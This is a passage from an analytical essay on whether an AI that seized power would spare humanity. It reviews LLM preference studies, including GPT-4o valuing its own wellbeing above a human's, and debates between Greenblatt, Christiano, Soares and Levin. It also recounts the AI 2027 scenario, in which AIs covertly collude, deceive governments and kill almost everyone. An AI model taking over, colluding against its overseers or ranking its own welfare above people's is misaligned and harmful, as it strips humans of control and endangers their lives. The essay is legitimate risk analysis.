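where *N* is the number of people and *U* is the value to the model. They compared groups by asking how many people from one the model valued as much as a given number from another. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated roughly 10 American lives as worth one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives as worth one atheist life. It put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. In some cases a model's preferences ran against particular individuals.

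Probably no developer intended these rankings, so they are some evidence that training can leave unplanned preferences about people. They are not evidence of indifference, because a model that values an American at a tenth of a Japanese person still values the American a hundred million times as much as a billionth of a Japanese person. The logarithmic curve may matter more, since it means that each tenfold increase in the number of people adds the same value. If a hegemon's preferences followed this curve up to the whole human population, saving ten thousand people instead of one would give it 40% of the gain from saving all eight billion. The researchers fitted the curve to much more modest questions, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an AI could prefer more lives to fewer and still have little reason to save most of them.

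Critics doubt that the models' answers reveal such settled preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two rating scales. When models had to lean one way or the other, their answers produced a hierarchy of countries like the one in *Utility Engineering*, but the scores were more uniform when the scale had a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models with answers such as "equal preference" and "depends" available. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

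Forcing a model to choose is a good way to expose a very weak preference, because the model can't say it is indifferent. But someone who has to choose between two identical coins will also pick one, so the method can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models similar questions while the models were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 1.2 million choices, the models' broad ranking of different kinds of outcome held up, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47, which would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one. The shifts were concentrated in judgements about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups, the ones that bear on how an AI would treat people.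 In a separate test that ranked countries, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and the smallest model was the least. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that inconsistent answers are a sign of several rankings inside one model, rather than noise around a single ranking.

If a model's concern for people depends on what it is doing, asking whether "the model" cares about them may be the wrong question. It might care more when writing to a worried patient than when planning a factory, and an AI with no rivals would spend far more of its time on work like planning factories.

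Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models to do anything. They first worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes, such as saving people of various nationalities. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices that hadn't been used to work them out. Then they had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a pretend competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

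When models were offered an outcome they ranked highly, their entries beat those written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Offering a favourite outcome also did no better than offering nothing. The models could write better, because entries written after direct appeals to try hard won 77% of comparisons. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, entries won only about 40%.

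The worse writing for harmful causes may show that training against harm affects what models do even when nobody asks them to object. The null result for lives saved is harder to interpret. Perhaps the rankings have no influence outside the questionnaire, or perhaps the models recognized that the sponsor was fictional. Mazeika and colleagues had found that when larger models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But naming an option resembles answering a questionnaire more than working harder for that option does.

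None of these experiments put a model under much pressure, because it could always choose the kinder outcome without losing anything. A better test would make a model choose between the life of a person it believes is real and something its training has pushed it hard towards, such as finishing a task. Even if a model passed, we wouldn't learn much about a hegemon, which would have had far more training than any current system and might have redesigned itself several times.

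The measurements show that present methods can produce preferences about people that nobody asked for, which makes it harder to be sure that a future AI would have no preferences about people, kind or unkind. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences become more alike as the models grow, probably because they learn from much the same text. If that continues, having several AI factions would do less to raise the chance that at least one cares about humans.

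### Whether taking power is itself evidence

The AI in the argument from slack has seized the world against its developers' wishes. It might still care about people, even if a kind AI wouldn't have done this.

How much a takeover tells us depends on how much caring would have discouraged it. Suppose that half of the AIs capable of taking power care about people and half don't, and that the caring ones do it *k* times as often as the others. Then the share of AIs in power that care is

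*k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

If caring makes no difference to how often AIs take power, *k* is 1 and the share stays at 50%. If caring AIs take power half as often as uncaring ones, the share falls to 33%, and if they do so a tenth as often, it falls to 9%.

For a weak preference, *k* should be close to 1. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for people wouldn't give up most of the reachable universe for their sake. It would take power just as readily as an indifferent AI, so the takeover is almost no evidence of whether it has this preference. A strong concern for what people want would deter a takeover much more, since most people don't want an AI to rule them. The takeover is therefore good but not conclusive evidence against strong concern. Carlsmith points out that an AI with perfect values about the long-term future might also take over, because power is useful for good aims as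 well as bad ones. On his account, an AI refrains from seizing power mainly because it is averse to the act itself. An AI can lack that aversion and still care what happens to people.

The takeover could also be indirect evidence that the AI doesn't care about humans. Developers use much the same training to make an AI obedient and to make it considerate, so if the AI seized power because that training failed, the training may have failed at both. This is more likely if the AI was only pretending to be obedient, and less likely if it learned to be helpful but took that too far. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models generally ranked outcomes lower if an AI gained power by force, although a few capable models did not. An AI that took power by force would be an exception to this pattern, or its preferences would have changed, so we can't assume that it kept the gentler preferences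 of the models researchers have tested.

How the AI took power would be better evidence of whether it cares about humans than the fact that it did, but still weaker evidence than we might expect. If it killed a billion people to raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, that wouldn't rule out slight kindness, because a slightly kind AI would have done the same.

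## Whether a slight preference earns a slight share of resources

Even if a hegemon weakly prefers that humans survive, the argument from slack still needs its last premise, that an AI with both the means and the preference acts on the preference. Greenblatt thinks it probably would, because a preference strong enough to earn humans a billionth of the AI's resources would be enough to keep them alive. Some of his readers think he has confused caring slightly about something with being willing to spend a small share of one's resources on it.

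### Peaches and apples

One commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes compared the AI to someone buying fruit. A person who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Even someone who likes a bit of variety might rotate among their five favourite fruits and never get to apples, their tenth favourite. The commenter concluded that, contrary to Greenblatt's view, a slight concern for humans would normally lead to no spending at all, unless the AI had some extra feature, such as a strong drive for variety.

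The example assumes that the two fruits have the same price. If a peach costs $1 and an apple costs half a cent, a dollar buys one peach, worth $5 to this shopper, or 200 apples, worth $10 in total. The shopper should then buy apples first, despite valuing each one a hundred times less than a peach. Similarly, sparing humanity would take very few of an AI's resources, and there is only one humanity to spare, so the AI could do it and spend everything else on what it prefers.

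So a slight preference can lead to action if satisfying it takes few enough resources. The commenter's stronger point is that a tiny fraction of the AI's resources can still be a large amount. If sparing Earth takes a billionth of the reachable universe, the AI gives up at least a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars, all of which it could use for something it likes more.

### What a linear AI would give up

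An AI is *linear* if each extra star is worth as much to it as the one before. Let *W* be the number of stars it could eventually own, *c* the share of them it loses by sparing humans, and *V* the value it puts on human survival, measured in stars. If it spares humans, it ends up with (1 − *c*)*W* stars plus something worth *V* stars to it. If it doesn't, it has *W* stars. It therefore spares them only if

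*V* > *c* × *W*

In the earlier inequality, *v* was the AI's concern as a share of its resources, *V* ÷ *W*. For a hegemon the two conditions are the same, but this version shows that the AI's total wealth matters.

A reader on the Redwood Research site described an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it can use as it likes. A star in human hands is worth only 10 units to it, so it would never give people more than they needed. It would lose 8 billion units by killing all 8 billion people, which the reader noted is much more than the Solar System is worth to it and much less than the reachable universe. The reader concluded that the AI would give up a small part of the universe to avoid killing anyone, for example by expanding more slowly. They thought an AI was very unlikely to turn out this way, but that if it did, people would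 live.

The numbers don't support that conclusion. At 1,000 units a star, 8 billion units is worth 8 million stars. About 2 × 10²¹ stars are within reach, and *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, gives the same figure for the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. The AI would therefore give up at most

8 × 10⁶ ÷ (2 × 10²¹) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵

of the total. Christiano's lowest estimate of what sparing humans takes, a trillionth, is 250 times more than that. A month's delay loses at least 25 billion stars, which is over 3,000 times more.

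The same limit can be expressed as a length of time. Ord estimates that about three galaxies pass out of reach each year, or nearly 10,000 stars a second. An AI that valued humanity at 8 million stars would therefore delay its expansion by about 14 minutes to save everyone on Earth. It would leave people the Sun, which is only one star, but it wouldn't slow its industry for a month to keep them alive. To wait that long, it would have to value each person at more than three stars, and the reader's AI values a person at a thousandth of a star.

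### Getting richer can make the AI less generous

The AI in this example has a *fixed-value preference*. Human survival is worth a set amount to it, so the share of its resources it would give up for humans shrinks as it grows richer. An AI with a *proportional preference* would give up the same share however rich it became. Greenblatt described the difference in his replies to the peaches commenter. With some kinds of caring, he explained, you would still set aside a billionth of your resources after discovering that you were extremely rich, while with others you would give up a fixed amount, which is a smaller fraction of a larger fortune.

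Ord (2020) wrote in *The precipice* that we should judge delay by the share of our potential lost each year, even though whole galaxies are slipping out of reach. That is the right measure for deciding whether to delay expansion to make it safer, because the safety and the loss both apply to the whole future. An AI with a fixed-value preference needs a different measure, because it has to weigh a growing number of stars against a value that stays the same.

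The next table applies this to the AI that values humanity at 8 million stars. It assumes that a month's delay always loses about one part in 60 billion. That is roughly right even for an AI confined to one galaxy, because uncollected stars burn their fuel at about that rate.

| What the AI expects to own | Stars lost in a month's delay | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | About 2 | Waits |
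| A million galaxies | About 2 million | Waits |
| Everything within reach | At least 25 billion | Doesn't wait |

This complicates the argument from slack, which treats a hegemon's enormous wealth as good for humans. The wealth does no harm if the AI's preference is proportional, but if it is a fixed-value preference, people would be safer under an AI that expected to stay in one galaxy than under one that expected to own everything.

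A hegemon would still be no worse for humans than a faction at war. In the earlier example, a faction that paused alone lost a sixth of the universe, and an AI that won't give up 25 billion stars won't give up that much either. But a hegemon could be worse for humans than factions under a treaty. Suppose ten equal factions are considering a treaty to pause together for a month, and each values human survival at 3 billion stars. Each would lose about 2.5 billion stars, so all ten would accept. A single winner with the same preference would lose all 25 billion and refuse.

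Similar training weakened the earlier case for a treaty, because the factions might all be indifferent to humans. With fixed-value preferences, similar training helps, because ten AIs that each care a little about the same people will together give up ten times as much as one.

### How fast the value of extra stars falls

An AI might instead get less from each extra star as it acquires more. Suppose it divides its resources between an amount *h* for humans and an amount *a* for its other aims, and wants to make this as large as possible:

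*e* log(*h*) + (1 − *e*) log(*a*)

With a logarithm, every doubling adds the same value, so going from one star to two is worth as much as going from a billion to two billion. The number *e* is the weight the AI puts on humans. One more unit of resources adds *e* ÷ *h* if it goes to humans and (1 − *e*) ÷ *a* if it goes elsewhere. The AI does best when the two are equal, which happens when

*h* = *e* × *W*

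With a proportional preference, a slight weight can earn a slight share. If *e* is a billionth, humans get a billionth of whatever the AI owns. That would be 2 trillion stars out of everything within reach, far more than a month's delay would lose.

The result depends on the logarithm in the second term. If the AI's concern for humans has diminishing returns but its other aims are linear, the second term becomes (1 − *e*)*a*, and the best value of *h* is *e* ÷ (1 − *e*). This doesn't depend on *W*, so humans get a fixed amount however rich the AI becomes. If *e* is a billionth and resources are measured in stars, they get a billionth of one star's output, about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. The peaches commenter also argued that Greenblatt's conclusion requires strong diminishing returns on everything else the AI wants.

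But the AI's returns may diminish more slowly than a logarithm's. Suppose that owning *W* stars is worth *W*ᵏ to the AI, where *k* is 1 for a linear AI and smaller for one that gets less from each extra star. A month's delay then loses the AI about *k* × *c* × *W*ᵏ. The table gives this loss as a multiple of the value of the AI's first star.

| *k* | What human survival must be worth, in first stars |
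|---|---|
| 1 | About 30 billion |
| 0.9 | About 220 million |
| 0.8 | About 1.5 million |
| 0.5 | About 0.4 |

An AI that valued humanity at 8 million first stars would wait the month if *k* were 0.8 but not if it were 0.9. If *k* were 0.5, so that four times as many stars were worth only twice as much, the AI would wait even if it valued all of humanity at only half a star. The peaches objection therefore works against AIs that value stars linearly or nearly so, but weakens quickly as *k* falls.

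Whether a real AI would be close to linear depends on how its aims combine. Suppose that 99 of the hundred wants Yudkowsky expects have limits, one is linear, and the AI adds them up. At the scale of billions of galaxies, the 99 are fully satisfied, so only the linear one loses anything from a delay. If it carries a hundredth of the total weight, the AI will wait a month only if it values humanity at about 300 million stars or more. That is a hundredth of the threshold for a wholly linear AI, but still nearly 40 times the 8 million in the reader's example.

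The hundred wants might instead work like parties in a coalition government, each with its own ministry and budget. A want with a billionth of the influence would get a billionth of the resources, even if another want could always make better use of them. The peaches commenter accepted that slight caring works like this in humans and in "parliaments of subagents", but thought this was a poor description of generic AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want. Nobody has shown which description fits a highly capable AI.

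Christiano's argument that every additional drive is another chance for kindness depends on whether a slight preference earns a slight share of resources. One kind drive among a hundred is enough if each drive has its own budget, but it might never affect what the AI does with a galaxy if the AI adds its drives together.

How the AI came to power is also evidence about whether it would act on a slight preference. Suppose humans offer an AI a guaranteed 2 trillion stars, but it could instead attempt a takeover, with one chance in ten of winning everything and nine in ten of ending up with a single star. The takeover is worth 2 × 10²⁰ stars on average, a hundred million times more than the offer, so a linear AI would attempt it. An AI with logarithmic value would take the offer, because it values the offer at 28 and the gamble at about 5. Risky takeovers would therefore tend to come from AIs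 with nearly linear aims, which are least likely to act on a slight preference. A takeover with almost no risk would be much weaker evidence, since either kind of AI might attempt it.

### Caring about people or about arrangements of matter

Large absolute numbers can make sparing people sound absurd. Another commenter under the Redwood Research notes estimated that advanced computers could carry out at least 10³⁵ operations per second for each kilogram of matter. They assumed that one person living in minimal comfort needs about 8 tonnes of supplies and surroundings, 100 times their own weight. Keeping that person alive for one second would then occupy matter that could have done 10³⁹ operations, roughly what all the computers in the world today would do in 3 billion years. The commenter thought this ruled out flesh-and-blood humans surviving a takeover.

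The estimated eight tonnes for each of 8 billion people is about one part in 100 billion of Earth's mass, and Earth is a tiny part of what the AI would own. An AI with a proportional preference would care about that share, while one with a fixed-value preference would care about the 3 billion years.

Greenblatt replied to the peaches commenter that by a small motive to keep humans alive, he meant that the AI would be willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of all resources to do so when it has to choose. He said he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He agreed that an AI might slightly prefer a world with humans in it and still sacrifice them for an extra galaxy, but he wouldn't call that caring enough.

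He also agreed that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans, who just happened to be using the matter first. But he doesn't think minds have to work like that, because people don't. Even fairly utilitarian people, he wrote, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their possessions when leaving them alone would take so small a share of resources. They care about what they do to someone who already exists, rather than seeing that person as one possible use of some atoms.

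This reply is persuasive about people. But if a small motive means a willingness to give up a billionth of everything, then the motive is by definition enough to cover a smaller loss, and the dispute is now about whether an AI would have such a motive. The people in Greenblatt's example also care about Earth more than slightly. Someone who turns down a hundred billion stars rather than kill 8 billion strangers objects strongly to killing, and an AI that took over the world against everyone's wishes is less likely to have that objection. An AI could still object weakly, enough to give up a billionth of its resources but not a thousandth. Human behavior is little help in judging how common that would be, since nobody has had to make a decision at that scale.

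A third commenter found it "absolutely bonkers" to suppose that a superintelligence would share humans' *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to care roughly as much about a few things as about a very large number of them. They thought that this habit, applied generally, would badly damage an AI's abilities, and it would, because an engineer who can't tell a saving of ten dollars from one of ten million will make poor decisions. But an AI that reserved a billionth of its resources for one purpose, and was perfectly sensitive to scale everywhere else, would lose only that billionth. Developers who train AIs to be capable would have little reason to remove such a quirk, and no particular reason to produce it.

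Greenblatt answered that he finds it plausible that a superintelligence's preferences would not be entirely linear, or would concern more than the final arrangement of matter, though they might be very inhuman. He claims only that the opposite isn't obvious.

Another participant described three ways an AI could care a little about humans. It might reserve a fraction of its wealth for them and have no competing wish. It might want to give similar fractions to a vast number of other things, which together matter more to it than humans do. Or it might look for the best use of each block of resources and always find one slightly better than keeping humans alive. The participant didn't see why Greenblatt thought the first was so much more likely than the other two. They put the chance that niceness alone would save humans at no more than about 25%, and said their own figure would be much lower.

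### Intending to spend and not spending

An AI with a proportional preference might still fail to act on it. One reason is the impatience described earlier. Three others concern how agents make decisions.

Greenblatt suggested that an AI might never attend to a very small priority. He wrote that people and organisations almost never do a good job of tiny, cheap priorities that are unlike the rest of their work. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue might in some sense care about a cause enough to spend a billionth of that, or $100, on it. But nobody there would start a $100 project, because the first meeting would use up more than $100 of staff time.

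In the long run, a billionth of the resources of an AI with no rivals would be 2 trillion stars, enough to justify a lot of deliberation about humans. But the AI would decide what to do about Earth at the start, when it has the most to do and the fewest resources. Suppose its computers then do as much thinking as 100 million people. A billionth of that is one person working one day in ten, which isn't enough to arrange housing for 8 billion people. A patient AI wouldn't limit itself to that, because it could draw on its future wealth. Even if it stopped everything for two days to think about humans, it would lose only about a trillionth of what it would eventually own.

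Neglecting humans would therefore be a mistake by the AI's own standards, and capable AIs presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, understand this about itself, and never get around to it. He adds that an AI directing a massive industrial expansion is probably better able than a company to handle small priorities. People would also be in places where it wanted to build, so they would come up in its plans even if it hadn't set aside time for them.

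Levin, in a later reply to Greenblatt on LessWrong, doubts that a rogue AI would be this orderly. When today's AIs defy people, he wrote, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or consciously malicious persona. He expects a significant share of takeovers to involve AIs that aren't calculating how many galaxies it takes to keep humans alive. For example, an AI might run a physics experiment whose results upset its picture of the world and lead it to try to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. An AI this erratic would have trouble taking over the world and keeping control of it, so his point probably applies less to an AI that has long been in control than to the weeks around a takeover, which people would still have to survive.

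The peaches commenter raised another difficulty, about plans with many steps. They borrowed a standard model of an imperfect decision-maker, who picks better options more often but not always. The chance of picking option *x* is

exp(*u*(*x*)) ÷ Σ exp(*u*(*y*))

where *u* is how much the agent values an option and the sum runs over all the options it has. Suppose an AI slightly favours sparing humans and so chooses it 55% of the time. If one choice settles the matter, people have a better than even chance. If sparing them takes ten steps, and the AI weighs the options afresh at each one, it completes all ten about once in 400 attempts. The other outcome doesn't need a plan, because people die if the AI just keeps building.

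The commenter concluded that a model's quick answer about what it would pick is a poor guide to what it would bring about through a long plan. This is another reason to be cautious about the questionnaires described earlier, in which models chose between two outcomes in one step. But the calculation assumes an AI that never commits itself. Once it has built the shelters, finishing the job takes less than starting it did, so each step makes the next more likely. An AI that noticed its own wavering could also commit itself at the first step by giving a subsystem the job and the resources to do it, which would raise its chance of sparing people back to 55%.

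The last difficulty is that small wishes compete with each other, as they would if Arnault tried to fund every $77 cause. A commenter under Yudkowsky's MIRI thread imagined how a future "GPT-100" would reply to humans begging it to spare Earth. It says that if it gave humans an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one, then the GPT-98s and the GPT-97s, and it asks why humans have an astronomically better claim than those models.

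The human share depends on how many wishes the AI has. If an AI with a proportional preference divided everything equally among *N* wishes, each would get 1 ÷ *N* of the total, and the human share would be enough for a month's delay as long as *N* was below 60 billion. An AI with a hundred wishes would be far below that limit. A single wish could cover many claimants, since an AI that cared slightly about every weaker mind in existence might count billions of old copies of itself along with the people. But the same month's delay could serve many of them at once, because it would keep Earth habitable for everybody on it.

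### Greenblatt's overall odds

Greenblatt combined his guesses about all of this into an estimate of how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He begins with his 85% chance of at least a small motive, from any source, to keep humans alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because of impatience, an uncoordinated race between AIs, or neglect. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is

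0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which would probably overcome those obstacles. Allowing for that cuts the 20% to about 15%.

He considers three ways in which people could die.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large fraction of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
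| AIs that want people dead, or want something as bad for them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry hasn't caused extinction | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, and he gives the total as about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings his estimate to about half of the people now living. He defines extinction as every human in this universe being dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

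Slack matters mainly for the first row. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive probably wouldn't prevent many deaths during the takeover, when killing people may help the AI win, or restrain an AI that actively wants people dead, but a large motive could do both.

On his figures, a single winner could also make only a limited difference. The 20% chance that a small motive fails includes the danger of a race between AIs, but he doesn't say how much of the 20% comes from that danger. If all of it did, having a single winner instead of rivals would raise the chance that people survive the industrial expansion from 68% to 85%. If half of it did, the chance would rise to about 77%. Security from rivals therefore matters on these numbers, but it matters less than the 85% chance that the motive exists, which security doesn't raise.

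The 85% also assumes that the motive is the kind that earns a share. The peaches commenter objected that small motives fail by default and work only in special cases. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of a large motive, which leaves a 55% chance of one that is only small. If large motives always work and small ones work 20% of the time instead of 80%, the chance that people survive the expansion is 30% plus 11%, or 41%. The commenter didn't give a number, so the 20% comes from swapping Greenblatt's estimated rates of success and failure.

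The part of the 85% that comes from trade is less vulnerable to this objection. A linear AI may ignore its own slight kindness, but it will accept any trade that gives it more than it gives up. The objection applies instead to its trading partners. Someone has to be willing to give up at least 25 billion stars to save the people of one planet, and a trading partner who valued humans at a fixed 8 million stars wouldn't do it either.

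After arguing with his commenters, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. He agrees that they are correlated, though, because evidence that humans wouldn't care about rescuing other humans would also be evidence against kindness in AIs. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. The argument from slack relies on the AI's own preferences, so the 35% for kindness is more relevant to it, and that is less than half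 of his original figure.

Levin expects far more deaths, about 89% of people on average if AI takes over, mainly because he doubts that many people would die and many survive. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also thinks that people would fight desperately if they saw the oceans about to boil, and that the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, he argues, the AI would need a "Goldilocks-level" preference, strong enough to make it choose a gentler takeover but too weak to prevent those deaths.

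His point about resistance is a good one for an AI that is still consolidating its control, but it is much weaker for a hegemon that can contain a revolt with a trillionth of its resources. It is also not especially strange for a preference to hold only when sparing people takes very few resources, since every weak preference behaves that way. The two estimates differ partly because Levin groups a tiny remnant of people kept in zoo-like conditions with extinction, while Greenblatt would count those people as survivors.

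## Whether the share would go to humans as they are

An AI could act on a preference for human survival without doing anything the surviving humans would be grateful for, as in Levin's zoo. Even if a hegemon set aside a billionth of its resources for something like human welfare, it would still have to decide how to use them, and it might prefer some other version of humans to people as they now exist.

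### Something the AI likes better

In his 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving existing weak agents what they want, in precisely the right way, the people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought an agent could easily spend less than that on one thing if it liked something very similar a little better.

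Soares said, for example, that he might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants. He wouldn't if he could instead spend the $5 on satisfying the fish in a way that also led them to become far more advanced and learn the meaning of friendship, because friendship is connected to everything else he values. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it friendship rather than satisfy its desires or leave it alone to mature. He therefore doubted that humans would devote even a millionth of their resources to pseudokindness, though he allowed that they might be kind.

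Soares's AI uses the whole human share, but on altered humans. Let *v* be the largest fraction of its resources it would give up for people as they are, *v*′ the largest fraction it would give up for a remade humanity, and *c* the fraction needed to keep either one alive. The AI compares *v* − *c* with *v*′ − *c*, so *c* cancels out, and making it smaller wouldn't change the choice. If *v* is 5 billionths, *v*′ is 5.1 billionths and *c* is 1 billionth, the AI remakes people, even though it was willing to give up five times what keeping them as they were would take.

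A hegemon might be rich enough to keep humans as they are and also make idealised ones. In the case of the young aliens, one could copy the whole civilisation, satisfy one copy and teach friendship to the other. Soares anticipated this suggestion and said he was sceptical. Whether it would work depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants some idealised humans to exist could make them elsewhere and leave the rest of us alone, but one that dislikes flawed humans could not.

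An idealised human might be very unlike anyone alive today. People's taste for sugar probably developed around fruit, yet many people prefer sweets, which are sweeter than any fruit. Another participant in the exchange expected an AI's concern for humans to end up favouring a similarly exaggerated version of them. In an example the participant called very speculative, a language model, which learned about people from their writing, might favour a mind much better than any person at producing internet text. Someone else bet that such highly optimised humans would still be people in the ways that matter. Even if that is right, they would have replaced the people alive now.

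### The cases on the companion site

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI with some human values will behave like a human with little influence. If an AI had every human value except the wish for novelty, it might repeat the same "best" day forever. They use this example to show how badly things could go if a single value were missing. They don't think it is plausible, because engineers who got that close could probably get the last value right too.

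They also argue that an agent's preferences distort one another. People want to preserve nature, but many would remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least give an anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive. Conservationists with unlimited technology would therefore not leave nature unchanged. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI might understand "free people getting what they want" if it did spend a millionth or a billionth of its resources on that.

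| What the AI does | What happens to people |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish, within a small budget of energy and matter | Someone wishes for the end of humanity and gets it |
| Separates people and gives each of them a limited supply of wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives |
| Builds a small world and satisfies every apparent preference | It satisfies spite and vengeance too, which people might have outgrown |
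| Governs by the values of the 2020s | Those values bind people who have become wiser over tens of thousands of years |
| Lets humanity develop, but steers it | People gradually become what the AI likes |
| Counts all animals almost equally as people | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise |
| Runs everyone as uploads in a simulation and leaves them alone | Whoever first masters the simulation becomes its permanent dictator |

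Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases "aren't predictions." Their main position, stated in the book's *Resources for Chapter 5*, is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. If it did, they expect the outcome would be much weirder than any they list.

Only some of the cases involve the distortion that Soares described with the fish. The AI that steers human development has a taste of its own that conflicts with what people want. The one that grants fatal wishes may have no such taste, and takes an ambiguous aim literally. The AI that leaves the uploads to a dictator interferes too little.

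The cases also differ in how bad they would be. The argument from slack only compares a hegemon with warring factions. By that standard, a world governed forever by the values of the 2020s is a success, at least for the people alive today, who mostly hold those values already. Their distant descendants would have more reason to object.

Humans could share with nematodes and still have far more than they need. Soil holds around 4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, or 50 billion for each person. If an AI reserved a billionth of the reachable stars and divided them equally by head, humanity would receive about 40 stars. The AI would also need to keep Earth habitable for both. People would be in danger mainly if the AI wanted to protect nematodes from them, for example by forbidding ploughing or the treatment of parasitic worms.

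The wishes seem more worrying because an AI could grant them with good intentions. Soares worried that people might gain power before wisdom. He said that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. People might also approve of each change to themselves and still become something they would have rejected at the start. He asked what an AI that respects preferences would do about a baby, who has never expressed a wish to grow up.

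### Creatures that approve

The scenario AI 2027 has the most detailed story of an AI that keeps something human but not humans themselves. It describes month by month how competition between the United States and China could end in an AI takeover. In the version where neither side slows down, an American company builds an AI called Agent-4. Its training has left it with a mix of drives, mostly to do impressive research and to gain knowledge and power, and almost no concern for what people want.

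Agent-4 designs a successor to protect its interests, and that successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two AIs persuade both governments to replace the two systems with a single one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' aims and has no rival. In 2030 it spends about three months building factories and solar panels around populated areas. It then decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the scans.

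Later, laboratories, datacentres and particle colliders cover Earth. Bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" spend all day in something like an office, reading reports on the AI's progress and excitedly approving of it, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

The story gives a possible origin for such a drive. An earlier model quickly learns in training to impress and flatter people because this helps it be a good assistant, and doing so gradually becomes a goal in itself. Creatures bred to approve of it would suit such an AI better than real people, who get bored and criticise.

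The notes to AI 2027 say that Consensus-1 could have preserved Earth, if Earth had been special to it, and taken its materials from Mercury and the asteroids instead. A scarcity of materials therefore doesn't explain why it destroys the human world. The notes also compare Agent-4 to the "conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, who can "cut out all posterity in what shape they please".

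One reader objected that killing everyone looks like a mistake by the AI's own standards. If it wanted something human-like to approve of its work, it would have been more efficient to take power from people and keep them alive than to kill them and engineer substitutes. One of the scenario's authors replied that they were very uncertain what AIs would want. The scenario depicted a grim case, but the author thought it quite plausible that such an AI would care enough about existing people to keep almost all of them alive, perhaps with decent though very weird lives.

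The reply gives two ways in which concern for people might not protect them. An AI that cared only about the total amount of good in the universe might kill everyone to make its industry grow 0.01% faster. One with a rule against killing might find a loophole, such as treating the deaths as an unintended side effect of deploying its successor. The scenario is therefore an example of how an AI could want human-like things without wanting humans, and its ending isn't presented as the only likely result of a takeover.

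### Asking people what they want

Christiano thought that Soares had misdescribed how kindness normally works. Most people change tactics if the creatures they are trying to help hate the help. They ask, learn that the creatures don't want to be murdered, and so don't murder them. Christiano accepted that some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce, might "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was an unusual feature of utilitarians.

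He imagined a weaker species whose members can communicate clearly and have preferences about as coherent as ours. Before humans arrive, two of them discuss whether the humans will kill everyone. One thinks humans gain nothing from murder and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, so perhaps they will leave the species alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources. The other is sure humans will have strong opinions about the species' society and will transform it into something as bad as death. Christiano sided with the first.

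Soares had argued that a helper would need to get people's *extrapolated volition* right, meaning what they would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more the people they wished to be. Christiano replied that a helper could avoid killing everyone without going nearly that far. In practice, respecting someone's preferences often involves autonomy, self-determination and attention to what they want in their current situation. These protect weak people without any theory of their ideal wishes. Christiano called it really misleading to suggest that only a very rare and precise form of caring could avoid things like murder.

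A third participant said that if you fear ruining some aliens by helping them, you can leave them alone and give them neither power nor wisdom. Others thought that non-interference might be the best starting point for defining pseudokindness. A planner that looks for the best outcome treats everything it leaves alone as a missed chance to improve something, while an agent that respects boundaries looks for offers it can make without manipulating anyone.

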